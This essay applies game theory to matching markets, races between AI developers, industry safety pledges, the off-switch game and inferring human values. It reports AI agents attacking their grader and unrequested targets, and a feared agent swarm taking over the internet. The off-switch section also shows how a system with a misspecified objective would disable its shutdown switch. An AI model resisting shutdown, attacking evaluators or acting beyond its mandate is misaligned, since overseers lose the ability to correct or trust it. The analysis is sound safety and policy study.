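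Roth also had something close to a controlled comparison. Several British regions had introduced clearing houses for young doctors in the 1960s and 1970s. The stable procedures in Edinburgh and Cardiff lasted, while Newcastle and Birmingham abandoned their unstable ones after doctors and hospitals began to make arrangements in advance. Two small unstable schemes in Cambridge and London survived, so stability isn't always necessary. John Kagel and Roth later reproduced the difference between the Newcastle and Edinburgh procedures in the laboratory, where only the procedure varied. For a designer who wants people to use the clearing house, the advice to make it stable has better support than most recommendations in economics.

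Advice to applicants is even simpler, but many don't follow it. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied a clearing house for graduate psychology programmes in Israel, where applicants could rank the same programme with and without a scholarship. About 19 per cent of those who ranked such programmes put the place without a scholarship above the one with it, or left out the one with it. Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek ran an experiment with 1,714 American medical students who had just gone through the real match, and 23 per cent submitted false rankings although truthful ranking was a dominant strategy. Some people may dislike the thought of rejection, and others may apply a rule that works in ordinary job markets. Those who only want the best available place need better advice, and the adviser doesn't have to know anything about their competitors.

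### Exchanging kidneys

Suppose Ann wants to give her husband a kidney but has the wrong blood type, and Ben has the same problem with his wife. If Ann's kidney suits Ben's wife and Ben's suits Ann's husband, the two couples can exchange. In 2004 Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver published a method for finding such exchanges among many couples, and then worked with surgeons in New England to set up a programme. The surgeons changed the model by initially limiting exchanges to two couples, because they wanted to perform all the operations in an exchange at the same time so that nobody could back out after receiving a kidney.

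Here doctors set the aim of more and better-matched transplants, and Congress had ruled out another way of pursuing it by making it a crime to buy or sell organs. An economist could have modeled a market in kidneys just as easily, and nothing in the mathematics of exchange determined which of the two models to use.

The programmes later ran into a problem because the first model had left out hospitals' strategic choices. Hospitals could match their easy cases internally and send only the difficult ones to the national pool. This served each hospital's own patients, but fewer people received kidneys overall. Itai Ashlagi and Roth proposed rewarding hospitals that contribute easy cases. Whether a hospital should put its own patients first is partly a question of medical ethics, but the theorists could show which rules would force it to choose between its own patients and those of other hospitals.

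### Advice that does not depend on the others

Bidding truthfully in a second-price auction, ranking truthfully as a proposing applicant and choosing zero in the two-person guessing game are all good advice even for someone who is completely wrong about the other players. In two-person zero-sum games, the equilibrium strategy still protects a player who misjudges her opponent, though another strategy might earn her more. In other games, equilibrium advice is only as good as the forecast that the other players will follow the equilibrium too, and the centipede player who trusted that forecast would have lost more than half of her possible earnings.

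Even a dominant strategy doesn't protect a player from mistakes about her own interests. An applicant who ranks City first for its reputation, but would have been happier at Hill, gains nothing from the proof that truthful ranking is her best strategy. People must also be able to see why the advice is good. In 2017 Shengwu Li compared the sealed second-price auction with one in which the price rises until all but one bidder have dropped out. In both, the sensible plan is to stop at one's true value, but his subjects followed it much more often in the rising-price auction, where a bidder only has to ask herself, at each price, whether she still wants to buy.

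## What models of competing AI developers can recommend

A *developer*, meaning a firm or state that builds advanced AI systems, can't ignore its rivals the way a bidder in a second-price auction can. If it slows down to make its systems safer, a rival may overtake it, but speeding up may help to cause a disaster that ruins them both. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of this problem, in which developers make a single choice and may sacrifice safety to finish first. In later models, developers can watch each other and change speed as they go.

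### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g*, slower than a racing firm advances. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a *hazard*, a yearly rate at which a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits.

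Suppose a year of racing increases a firm's capability enough to raise its own profits by 12 per cent and lower its rival's by 2 per cent, so both gain 10 per cent a year when both race. The threshold rises at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5), the firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. These figures are invented. Both firms start at the threshold.

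If both firms *pace*, advancing only as fast as the threshold, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year without any risk. Subtracting this growth from the discount rate leaves 10 per cent, so each firm's future profits are worth 1/0.10 = 10 times its current yearly profit. If both race, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year, but the hazard adds to the discount rate, so the multiple is 1/(0.05 + hazard).

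| Hazard a year | Joint pacing is worth | Joint racing is worth | Chance of disaster in 20 years of racing | Which is an equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 10 | 12.5 | 45% | Racing |
| 0.055 | 10 | 9.5 | 67% | Racing and pacing |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | 80% | Pacing |

The last column follows from Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem, which covers strategies that depend only on the two capabilities and the threshold. With a constant hazard, the lower boundary is 1 − *g* times the growth from joint racing, here 0.05. The upper boundary is 1 − *g* times the growth from a firm's own progress, here 0.06.

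The lower boundary exists because no rival can go faster than full speed. A firm that races from the start stays at the front whatever its rival does, so it faces the same risk as in a joint race and earns at least as much. At a hazard of 0.03, each firm can secure an expected 12.5 by racing, so it won't accept the 10 it would get from pacing.

Firms could also make threats that depend on everything that has happened so far. A second theorem covers these strategies and shows that racing is still the only outcome if the firms discount the future enough. Here the discount rate plus the hazard is 0.18, above the threshold of 0.148. If a firm instead gained 14 per cent from its own progress and lost 4 per cent from its rival's, the threshold would be 0.212. Joint racing would still bring 10 per cent growth, but the theorem would no longer rule out other outcomes.

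Between the two boundaries, both firms would rather pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens does best to race too. By slowing down, it would gain only a short period of safety and lose any lead it had. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm slightly ahead of such a rival gets 0.3448 per unit of current profit if it races at once, and 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up. The firms are in the same position as the stag hunters, and neither can learn from a list of equilibria what the other will do.

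Above the upper boundary, a firm with a small lead gains by holding back briefly even if its rival never slows, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. But even where pacing is an equilibrium, the firms may still race if both are already too far above the threshold when they consider stopping. To return to safety, they would have to forgo growth while safety catches up, and they would still be exposed to the hazard. With a hazard of 0.055, waiting is worth it only if they are less than about three months of full-speed progress above the threshold. With a hazard of 0.08, the limit is about fourteen months.

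Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive. If the threshold rises at 0.8 of full speed instead of 0.5, pacing is worth 14.3 and the boundaries fall to 0.02 and 0.024. A hazard of 0.03, which previously made racing the only equilibrium, is now high enough to make pacing the equilibrium. This gives anyone who wants the firms to slow down a reason to fund safety research, provided the research makes the threshold rise faster. In the model, the threshold rises on its own and everyone can see where it is.

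### Who bears the disaster

At a hazard of 0.03, the firms are not in a prisoner's dilemma, since each gets 12.5 if both race and only 10 if both pace. They would choose to race even if they merged or signed a binding contract. Yet the chance of a disaster within 20 years is 45 per cent. The firms accept it because discounting makes distant profits worth little to them and because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh state this last assumption in a footnote and add that firms would find it easier to pace if they took any of society's losses into account.

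Whether racing does more harm than good depends on how much a disaster would cost people outside the two firms. Suppose it would cost them *L* times one firm's current yearly profit. At the firms' own discount rate, the expected cost to outsiders is *L* × 0.03/0.18, or *L*/6. The two firms together gain 5 times that yearly profit by racing instead of pacing, so if outsiders gain nothing from faster progress, racing does more harm than good once *L* exceeds 30. If we discount outsiders' losses at 1 per cent a year, the threshold falls to about 7. The losses from a disaster that killed millions of people would far exceed either threshold. Faster progress may also bring cures and cheaper goods, which would raise both thresholds.

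### Progress that rivals cannot see

A developer may have more capable systems in-house than it has released. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model by assuming that a system becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag. The firms can then sustain pacing with a version of Skyrms's "trigger" strategy, in which each firm races only after it sees its rival speed up. A firm that cheats can race unseen until the lag runs out, and by then it has a lasting lead. With *g* = 0.5, a one-year lag gives the cheating firm a lead of half a year's full-speed progress.

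In the example with a hazard of 0.055, pacing is an equilibrium if the lag is no longer than about 6.8 years. At a hazard of 0.051, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the limit is about one year. Below 0.05 no amount of openness makes pacing an equilibrium, and above 0.06 it is one at any lag. Joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

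Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by admitting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI systems. This is the most practical recommendation to come from the model, but it applies only if the hazard is in the middle range and the evaluators' findings reach rivals. An evaluator who reports only to the company's board doesn't shorten the lag.

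The assumption that danger begins with release is doubtful. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), by the head of the AI company Anthropic, discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the "grader" that was evaluating their performance. If unreleased systems can do this, keeping them in-house doesn't remove the risk, which is another reason to let outsiders see them.

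### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three laboratories that each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain. When the laboratories race, they complete the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same share for all three, the period takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 per cent.

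Only the 69 months are a result of the model. Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75 per cent, taking both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories would spend half of their computing power on research, and set the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce this.

Only a strong contest produces such a fast race. A laboratory deciding whether to delay another month compares the reduction in total hazard with what it would lose by arriving later. Under the common rule, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts total hazard by 0.0025, which is the monthly discount rate. A racing laboratory needs a cut of about 0.083 to justify the same delay. Of this, 0.0025 comes from discounting, 0.005 from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 0.075 from the contest. In this contest, a laboratory that is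 a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of the prize, instead of the one third it would have if all three were level.

How far these figures support aiming policy at the prize depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 91 per cent of the difference between racing and coordination. If Gan first makes each laboratory count all the danger it adds, removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of that difference. The two causes multiply each other, so one can't use the model to work out how much of the danger is due to either alone.

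The results also depend on how dangerous the takeoff is. When Gan refits the model to a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent. If the chance at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, no strength of contest makes laboratories spend half of their computing power on research. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are between 5 and 10 per cent. Those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed, so they don't refute the calibration, but someone who finds them reasonable has little reason to rely on the 69 months.

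Gan says that the common rule is not a social optimum. It maximises what the laboratories jointly expect to gain, leaving out the benefits to their customers and everyone else's losses in a catastrophe. Counting those losses would favour an even slower pace, while counting the customers' wait would favour a faster one. The rule also cuts capability research to 0.06 per cent of computing power, which almost stops it. If the rule can delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the best common research share is 7.7 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 47 per cent.

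Gan proves that laboratories in this model would slow to the coordinated pace even without a common rule if they all published their findings on capabilities immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each laboratory would bear all the danger that its own research added. But real publication takes time, laboratories keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what the others publish.

### What follows if racing is an equilibrium

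Suppose Fudenberg and Koh's model fits the industry and the hazard is 0.03, so racing is the equilibrium. We would still need a further premise to conclude that it is acceptable for a particular developer to race, that a regulator should intervene, or even that developers will race.

We can conclude that a developer *may* race only if we add a premise about what is permissible, such as that a firm may do whatever pays best given what its rivals do, even if strangers bear the risk. Few people would accept this from a factory owner who dumps poison in a river because the other factories do. A more plausible premise is that a firm may do something risky if the risk would be just as great without its involvement. But the firm would then have to show that this is true, and an equilibrium shows only that the firm would earn less by slowing down.

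The conclusion that a regulator should intervene depends on the premise that governments ought to prevent losses to third parties when they can do so at an acceptable cost. The model can help choose the intervention, because the right one depends on the hazard. At a hazard of 0.03, the firms would race even if they made an agreement, so someone who represents the rest of society has to impose the slower pace. At 0.055, both firms want to pace and may need only permission to coordinate and a way to check on each other. At 0.08, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't, so a regulator may have less to do, unless the firms are already far above the threshold.

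Neither model includes the downsides of intervening. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government action could mainly protect established firms and their profits, and Gan notes that a common rule raises questions of competition law. Competition also doesn't always make products less safe. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models competing companies, such as travel agencies, that buy the same language model for their chatbots and lose money when the chatbots give customers bad advice. These companies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits, while the supplier of the language model may invest too little because it doesn't receive all the benefit. Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes, but in that setting a regulator who believed that competition always reduces safety would look for underinvestment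 among the competing companies and could miss it at the supplier.

The conclusion that developers *will* race is a forecast, so it needs factual premises but no moral one. Developers have to care about profits in the way the model assumes, agree on the hazard, and respond to it as the model's firms do. People who played the centipede game for money departed from its equilibrium, which is much simpler than this one. If the hazard is in the middle range, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the model doesn't yield a forecast.

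The heads of several American AI companies recently supported Amodei's call to slow down, but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that major companies were still investing heavily in more capable systems. This spending could mean that they are racing, or that they would slow down if they could trust each other.

### "If we stop, others will not"

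Developers often defend their pace by saying that others would carry on without them. This argument is strongest when several developers are close together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the more capable firm. If two firms are level and one pauses while the other keeps racing, the hazard does not change, but the firm that paused loses its place at the front and its influence on the technology. If it was the more careful of the two, the world may be worse off. A developer at the front can also study the most capable systems. Amodei argues that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the ones they had then, whereas they can from current models.

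Gan's model gives a different result because each laboratory adds its own risk. If one of the three slows to the coordinated pace, the others reduce their research from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is only 27 per cent of the improvement that the common rule would achieve. Most of it comes from the laboratory's own restraint, since the chance would fall to about 61 per cent even if its rivals didn't react. Whether stopping alone is useless therefore depends partly on whether the danger comes from the single most capable system or from every advanced system. The answer is an assumption in each model, so neither can settle the question.

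Rivals' behaviour also depends on how dangerous they think the technology is. Using the figures above for two firms, suppose one pauses for good. The other then controls the frontier alone and has its own profits to protect. It will race if the hazard is below 0.06 and keep to the threshold if it is higher. A developer who says that the others will not stop is therefore assuming that they think the danger is small, and needs evidence that they do. It is awkward to argue both that the technology is extremely dangerous and that every competitor will ignore the danger.

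The strongest reply is that every developer can make the same argument. If each of three developers says that the other two will carry on, each gives the others evidence that they are right. In the middle range of hazards, all three may be right and still be worse off than if they had paced together. The argument shows at most that a developer shouldn't stop unconditionally and alone. It leaves open whether the developer should go at full speed and whether it should offer to slow down if the others do. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for hazards below an upper limit, such an offer can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both firms value pacing at least as highly as racing.

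Publicizing models of races may make racing more likely. If both hunters in a stag hunt read that rational hunters always chase hares, each may lose confidence in the other and chase a hare, making the claim self-fulfilling. A widely reported proof that "racing is the only equilibrium" could affect developers in the same way, especially if the reports omit the condition that the hazard is low.

Politicians and newspapers talk about an AI race, but this is not evidence that the models influenced them, because people talked about races before anyone proved theorems about them. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The models could also encourage restraint, since a developer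 who learns from Fudenberg and Koh that pacing can be an equilibrium has more reason to expect restraint from a rival who has read the same paper.

### What the developers promised

Anthropic's self-imposed *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires additional safeguards as models reach specified levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Such a rule is based on the danger of the developer's own models. The decision is hard when a model reaches one of these levels before the safeguards are ready and a rival is close behind. What the company should do then depends on how much its lead is worth compared with the risk, and on who would bear that risk.

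In September 2026 Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". This is a prescription, and he gave reasons for it that are not in any model of profits. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thought that society should have a say in how people use the technology. His plan has three steps:

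- AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, without waiting for others. This fits the race models well, because admitting evaluators sets a company back much less than slowing down and may give rivals the evidence they need. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the call. According to Outlook India, however, he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from release. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, withholding capabilities would lengthen the lag and make pacing harder to sustain, unless outsiders could see what the companies were withholding.

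The two models lead to different conclusions about another proposal in the essay. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" because laws take time. Gan argues that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, since each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. But in Gan's model, laboratories choose one research share for the whole period and can't punish cheating. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish it, and a voluntary pledge holds there if the hazard is high enough and cheating is discovered quickly. A company deciding whether to trust such a pledge should therefore ask how quickly it would discover a violation and what it could still do about it.

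Anthropic also has an interest in the matter. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the essay, and a pace limit could help companies that are already ahead. That is a reason to want evidence about the risk from people who don't stand to gain, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The Accord isn't legally enforceable,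 although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method.

The signatories wrote that they were committed to these controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). They could promise this without worrying much about their rivals, because none of the controls requires anyone to slow down. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

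Gan applies the model to the Accord and concludes that it will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much by speeding up. The Accord could still lower the risk by making laboratories put more effort into safety. If every laboratory spent 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent, even though they would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 per cent. But the Accord doesn't require a fivefold increase in safety spending, and Gan's model doesn't measure how well audits work. An audit that stopped one attack like the one on Hugging Face would be useful even if it didn't affect the speed of the race.

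Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who are to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. The force's stated purpose is to keep America leading the world in AI. Officials with that aim could accept the theorems about the danger of racing and still recommend speed if they thought a foreign rival would race anyway.

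Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, went further than the Accord. He proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the whole industry. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that AI has great benefits, that it can be built safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. The last reason is a version of "if we stop, others will not". He added that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop".

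That last promise doesn't fit the race argument. If stopping is pointless because others will carry on, it is just as pointless when the technology turns out to be unsafe. Someone who would stop in that case must think either that a developer shouldn't take part in building something so dangerous, whatever its rivals do, or that its example would influence those rivals. Amodei does believe that example can influence rivals, and describes a "race to the top" in which companies adopt each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He says that Anthropic's founders expected the company to reduce the overall risk from AI, but also concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field.

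Gan's model supports the concession. In it, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories and 75 per cent with three. But the three laboratories are identical, and none can make the others more careful, so the model leaves out the effect that Amodei relies on. Whether Anthropic has made the industry safer is a historical question about what its competitors would have done without it.

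The speed limits he proposes resemble the common rule that does so well in Gan's model, but a legislator would still have to choose the limit. Fudenberg and Koh's answer is the speed at which safety advances, which nobody yet knows how to measure. Gan's answer of 69 months is the pace that would suit three laboratories if only their interests are considered.

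## What models of overseers can say about the objectives they set

An *overseer* is a person or body that sets an AI system's objective or corrects it later. Game theorists treat the overseer and the system as two players. They put the overseer's aim into the payoffs at the start, then work out what the system will do given the objective it has. Economists use similar models for a company that sets wages to get good work from an employee with his own aims. Unlike the company, an AI system's designers also choose what it aims at, but they can choose badly because nobody can write down everything an overseer cares about.

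### When a system leaves its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would let a person switch it off. A system with a fixed objective usually has a reason to resist, because it can't pursue that objective once it is off. Stuart Russell, a co-author, gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

In the off-switch game, the system can carry out an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. She knows what the action is worth to her, and although the system doesn't, its designers gave it the same payoff as hers.

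Suppose a household system is clearing Ann's attic and finds a box of old papers. Throwing them out is worth 4 to Ann if they are rubbish and −5 if she still needs them. The system puts the chance that they are rubbish at 0.6.

| The system's choice | Papers are rubbish (0.6) | Ann needs them (0.4) | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Throws them out | 4 | −5 | 0.4 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
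| Asks Ann, who always judges correctly | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Asks Ann, who errs at rate *e* either way | 4(1 − *e*) | −5*e* | 2.4 − 4.4*e* |

If Ann always judges correctly, asking her raises the expected payoff by 2.0 compared with acting, because her veto removes a 0.4 chance of losing 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking such a person is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the system is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. Ann's answer is free information about what she wants, and such information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who uses it well.

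If Ann makes mistakes, asking is worth more than acting only when her error rate *e* is below 2.0/4.4, or about 0.45. At an error rate of one half, asking is worth 0.2, the same as switching the system off at random half the time, because Ann's decision no longer depends on whether the papers are valuable.

The limit on Ann's error rate falls as the system becomes more confident. If it puts the chance that the papers are rubbish at 0.95, acting is worth 3.55 and asking is worth 3.8 − 4.05*e*, so it will ask only if Ann errs less than about 6 per cent of the time. This may be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident system would treat a competent adult the same way.

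Their own model is more realistic than a fixed error rate because in it the human errs mostly when little is at stake. If the system's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from asking is σ²*s* − |μ|*c*, where *s* is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with the action's value and *c* is the chance that the human overrules the system's best guess. The second term is what the system would lose if it were overruled that often at random. The system therefore gains from asking when it is uncertain and the human's decisions depend strongly on the action's value.

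*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lets the error rate depend on whether the action is good or bad. If Ann's only mistake is to keep rubbish, the system should ask unless she keeps more than 83 per cent of it. If her only mistake is to throw out things she needs, asking is never worse than acting, even if she approves everything. But an overseer who approves everything provides no protection, so a system's willingness to ask doesn't show that the oversight works.

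The result is that a system will let its overseer switch it off if it aims only at what she values, is unsure what that is, and expects her to err rarely enough. The first condition matters most. Suppose the designers rewarded the system for empty shelves instead, so that throwing out the papers is worth 4 to it whether or not Ann needs them. Asking her first is worth only 2.4, because a careful Ann would stop it 40 per cent of the time, so the system would rather disable the switch. The game explains why a system that already shares Ann's aim would accept correction, but it doesn't explain how to build such a system.

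The model also leaves Ann's aim unexamined. If she is destroying the papers to hide a fraud, the payoffs may be the same, since the fraud's victims are not players in the game, and the system will defer to her in the same way.

Even an innocent Ann may object to the payoffs. Once she errs more than 45 per cent of the time, the system clears her attic without asking, for her own good. Many people would say it should ask anyway, because the papers are hers. A theorist can account for this by adding a value *v* for being asked, and with *v* = 1 the system doesn't stop asking until her error rate passes 68 per cent. But the theorist first has to decide how much her right to choose is worth.

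### Working out what people want from what they do

The system in the attic also needs to estimate how often Ann makes mistakes, and it may not be able to learn this by watching her. If she lets it throw out the papers, she may be judging correctly that she wants them gone, or she may need them and be making a mistake.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* methods infer a person's aims from her behaviour. Most assume that she chooses the best option, apart from random mistakes, but real people also make systematic ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a system could infer if it didn't know how rational she was. They represent a person as a *reward function*, which scores each act in each situation by how well it serves her aims, paired with a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The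 planner contains all her skill, bias and weakness. A pair fits if its planner, given its reward function, produces exactly what she does.

A dieter passes a bakery on her way home and buys a bun. The first three pairs below are Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, applied to her.

| What she wants | How she chooses | How a system might "help" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, since all outcomes are equal to her | She would do the same whatever she wanted | It has no reason to do anything |
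| To do exactly what she does at each moment | She takes the most rewarding act available | It buys her the bun |
| To avoid everything she does | She takes the least rewarding act available | It keeps her away from the bun |
| To lose weight | She plans sensibly but gives in to the smell of bread | It suggests a detour |
| To avoid losing weight | She acts as the previous dieter would, because she treats each aim as its opposite | It encourages her to eat more |

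All five pairs predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the system already has a full description of what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't help. They prove that every reward function fits her behaviour when combined with some planner. Whatever the system does for her, it might have the wrong reward function, and its loss could be at least half the worst possible loss.

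Scientists often choose the simplest explanation in such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every pair that fits contains enough information to reproduce the dieter's behaviour, and the first three pairs add very little to it. For the second pair, a programmer only has to score each act she performs 1 and every other act 0, and add an instruction to pick the highest score. The sensible pair seems to need much more information, such as how strongly the smell of bread affects her, whether it affects her more when she is tired, and which of her other purchases were mistakes. The absurd explanations therefore seem simpler. Choosing by simplicity also can't decide between the last two rows, since a programmer can turn one into the other by reversing the reward function and the planner, which takes only a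 few more symbols.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that makes the sensible pair the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such contrived languages by assumption. Their claim that sensible pairs are complex is a conjecture, supported by the long failure to find a simple rule for separating people's aims from their mistakes. The result about reversed aims doesn't depend on that conjecture, and it alone shows that a system cannot use a preference for simplicity to decide whether to help the dieter or hinder her.

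People nevertheless infer each other's aims every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone, and call these "normative assumptions". They hope that a few of these, with enough data, would let a system infer the rest.

They also call their result an instance of Hume's is-ought problem, but this treats two problems as one. The first is how to infer what the dieter wants from her behaviour. What she wants is a fact about her, so this means inferring one fact from another, and an assumption about psychology, such as "people seldom do the opposite of what they want", may solve it. The second is whether a system should help her lose weight if she is already dangerously thin, and knowing exactly what she wants doesn't answer that.

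### From what people choose to what they ought to choose

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, accuse some designers of skipping that further question. They call this mistake the *naturalistic fallacy*, their name for deriving an "ought" from an "is", as in "few people tell the truth, so not telling the truth is ethical". One of their examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn conversation from users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied with similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down.

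The inference from what people value to what machines ought to value becomes valid if a designer adds the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues reject this premise. Most people cheat a little, for instance, and people don't want to have all the values they observe in others, let alone build them into machines.

Designers often rely on a better premise without stating it. One robotic wheelchair, for example, learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. Kim and colleagues point out that on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle people. The wheelchair behaved well because its designers had chosen well-behaved pedestrians for it to copy, so the ethical judgement came from the designers and not from the data.

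The Moral Machine, a website about accidents involving self-driving cars, asks visitors to choose who should survive and has collected more than 30 million answers. One group of researchers combined such answers using a voting rule that gives each option points. To conclude that the winning option is right, someone has to assume that whatever gets the most points is right. Kim and colleagues challenge this assumption with the example of a Pennsylvania constitutional convention in the 1830s, which decided by 77 to 45 to deny Black men the right to vote.

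The accusation doesn't apply to everyone who collects preferences. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), by the same three writers, accepts that treating the Moral Machine's results as a summary of what people in different cultures prefer is no fallacy. A company can also train a system to please its customers without claiming that whatever pleases them is right, but it then needs another reason to think that pleasing them is acceptable.

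Kim and colleagues propose that designers take ethical principles from moral philosophy and use observation only to apply them. One principle is that a person's reasons for an act must still make sense if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Someone who steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it fails this test, because shops would lock up their watches if everyone did the same. Whether shops would do so is a factual question that a survey might help answer. The proposal separates facts from principles, but the principle is still a moral premise. Kim and colleagues think it follows from the nature of reasons, while someone who judges acts only by their consequences would not accept it as a final test.

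*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) extends the criticism to the main methods of training language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the system to score well on those predictions. Someone may pick answer A over answer B out of moral conviction, a passing mood or a wish to conform, because she misunderstood the answers, or to influence what the system does later, but the recorded choice is the same in every case. Spizzirri concludes that such data *underdetermine* what people ought to choose (different views about it fit the data equally well) and that more data of the same kind won't help.

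This argument is too strong for some of his cases. A researcher can explain the answers again to see whether the person misunderstood them, or repeat the comparison a week later to see whether her choice reflected a passing mood. More data can show what she stably prefers when she understands the options. The argument does hold for the last step, because a stable and well-informed preference may still be cruel.

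Economists and philosophers have tried to correct for mistakes by asking what people would choose with full information, or by ignoring choices driven by addiction. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that someone has to decide what counts as full information and which influences to ignore. Data on preferences don't settle this. If a woman scrolls through videos until three in the morning, a system can record that she chose each one, but treating the last fifty as a lapse requires a view about what is good for her.

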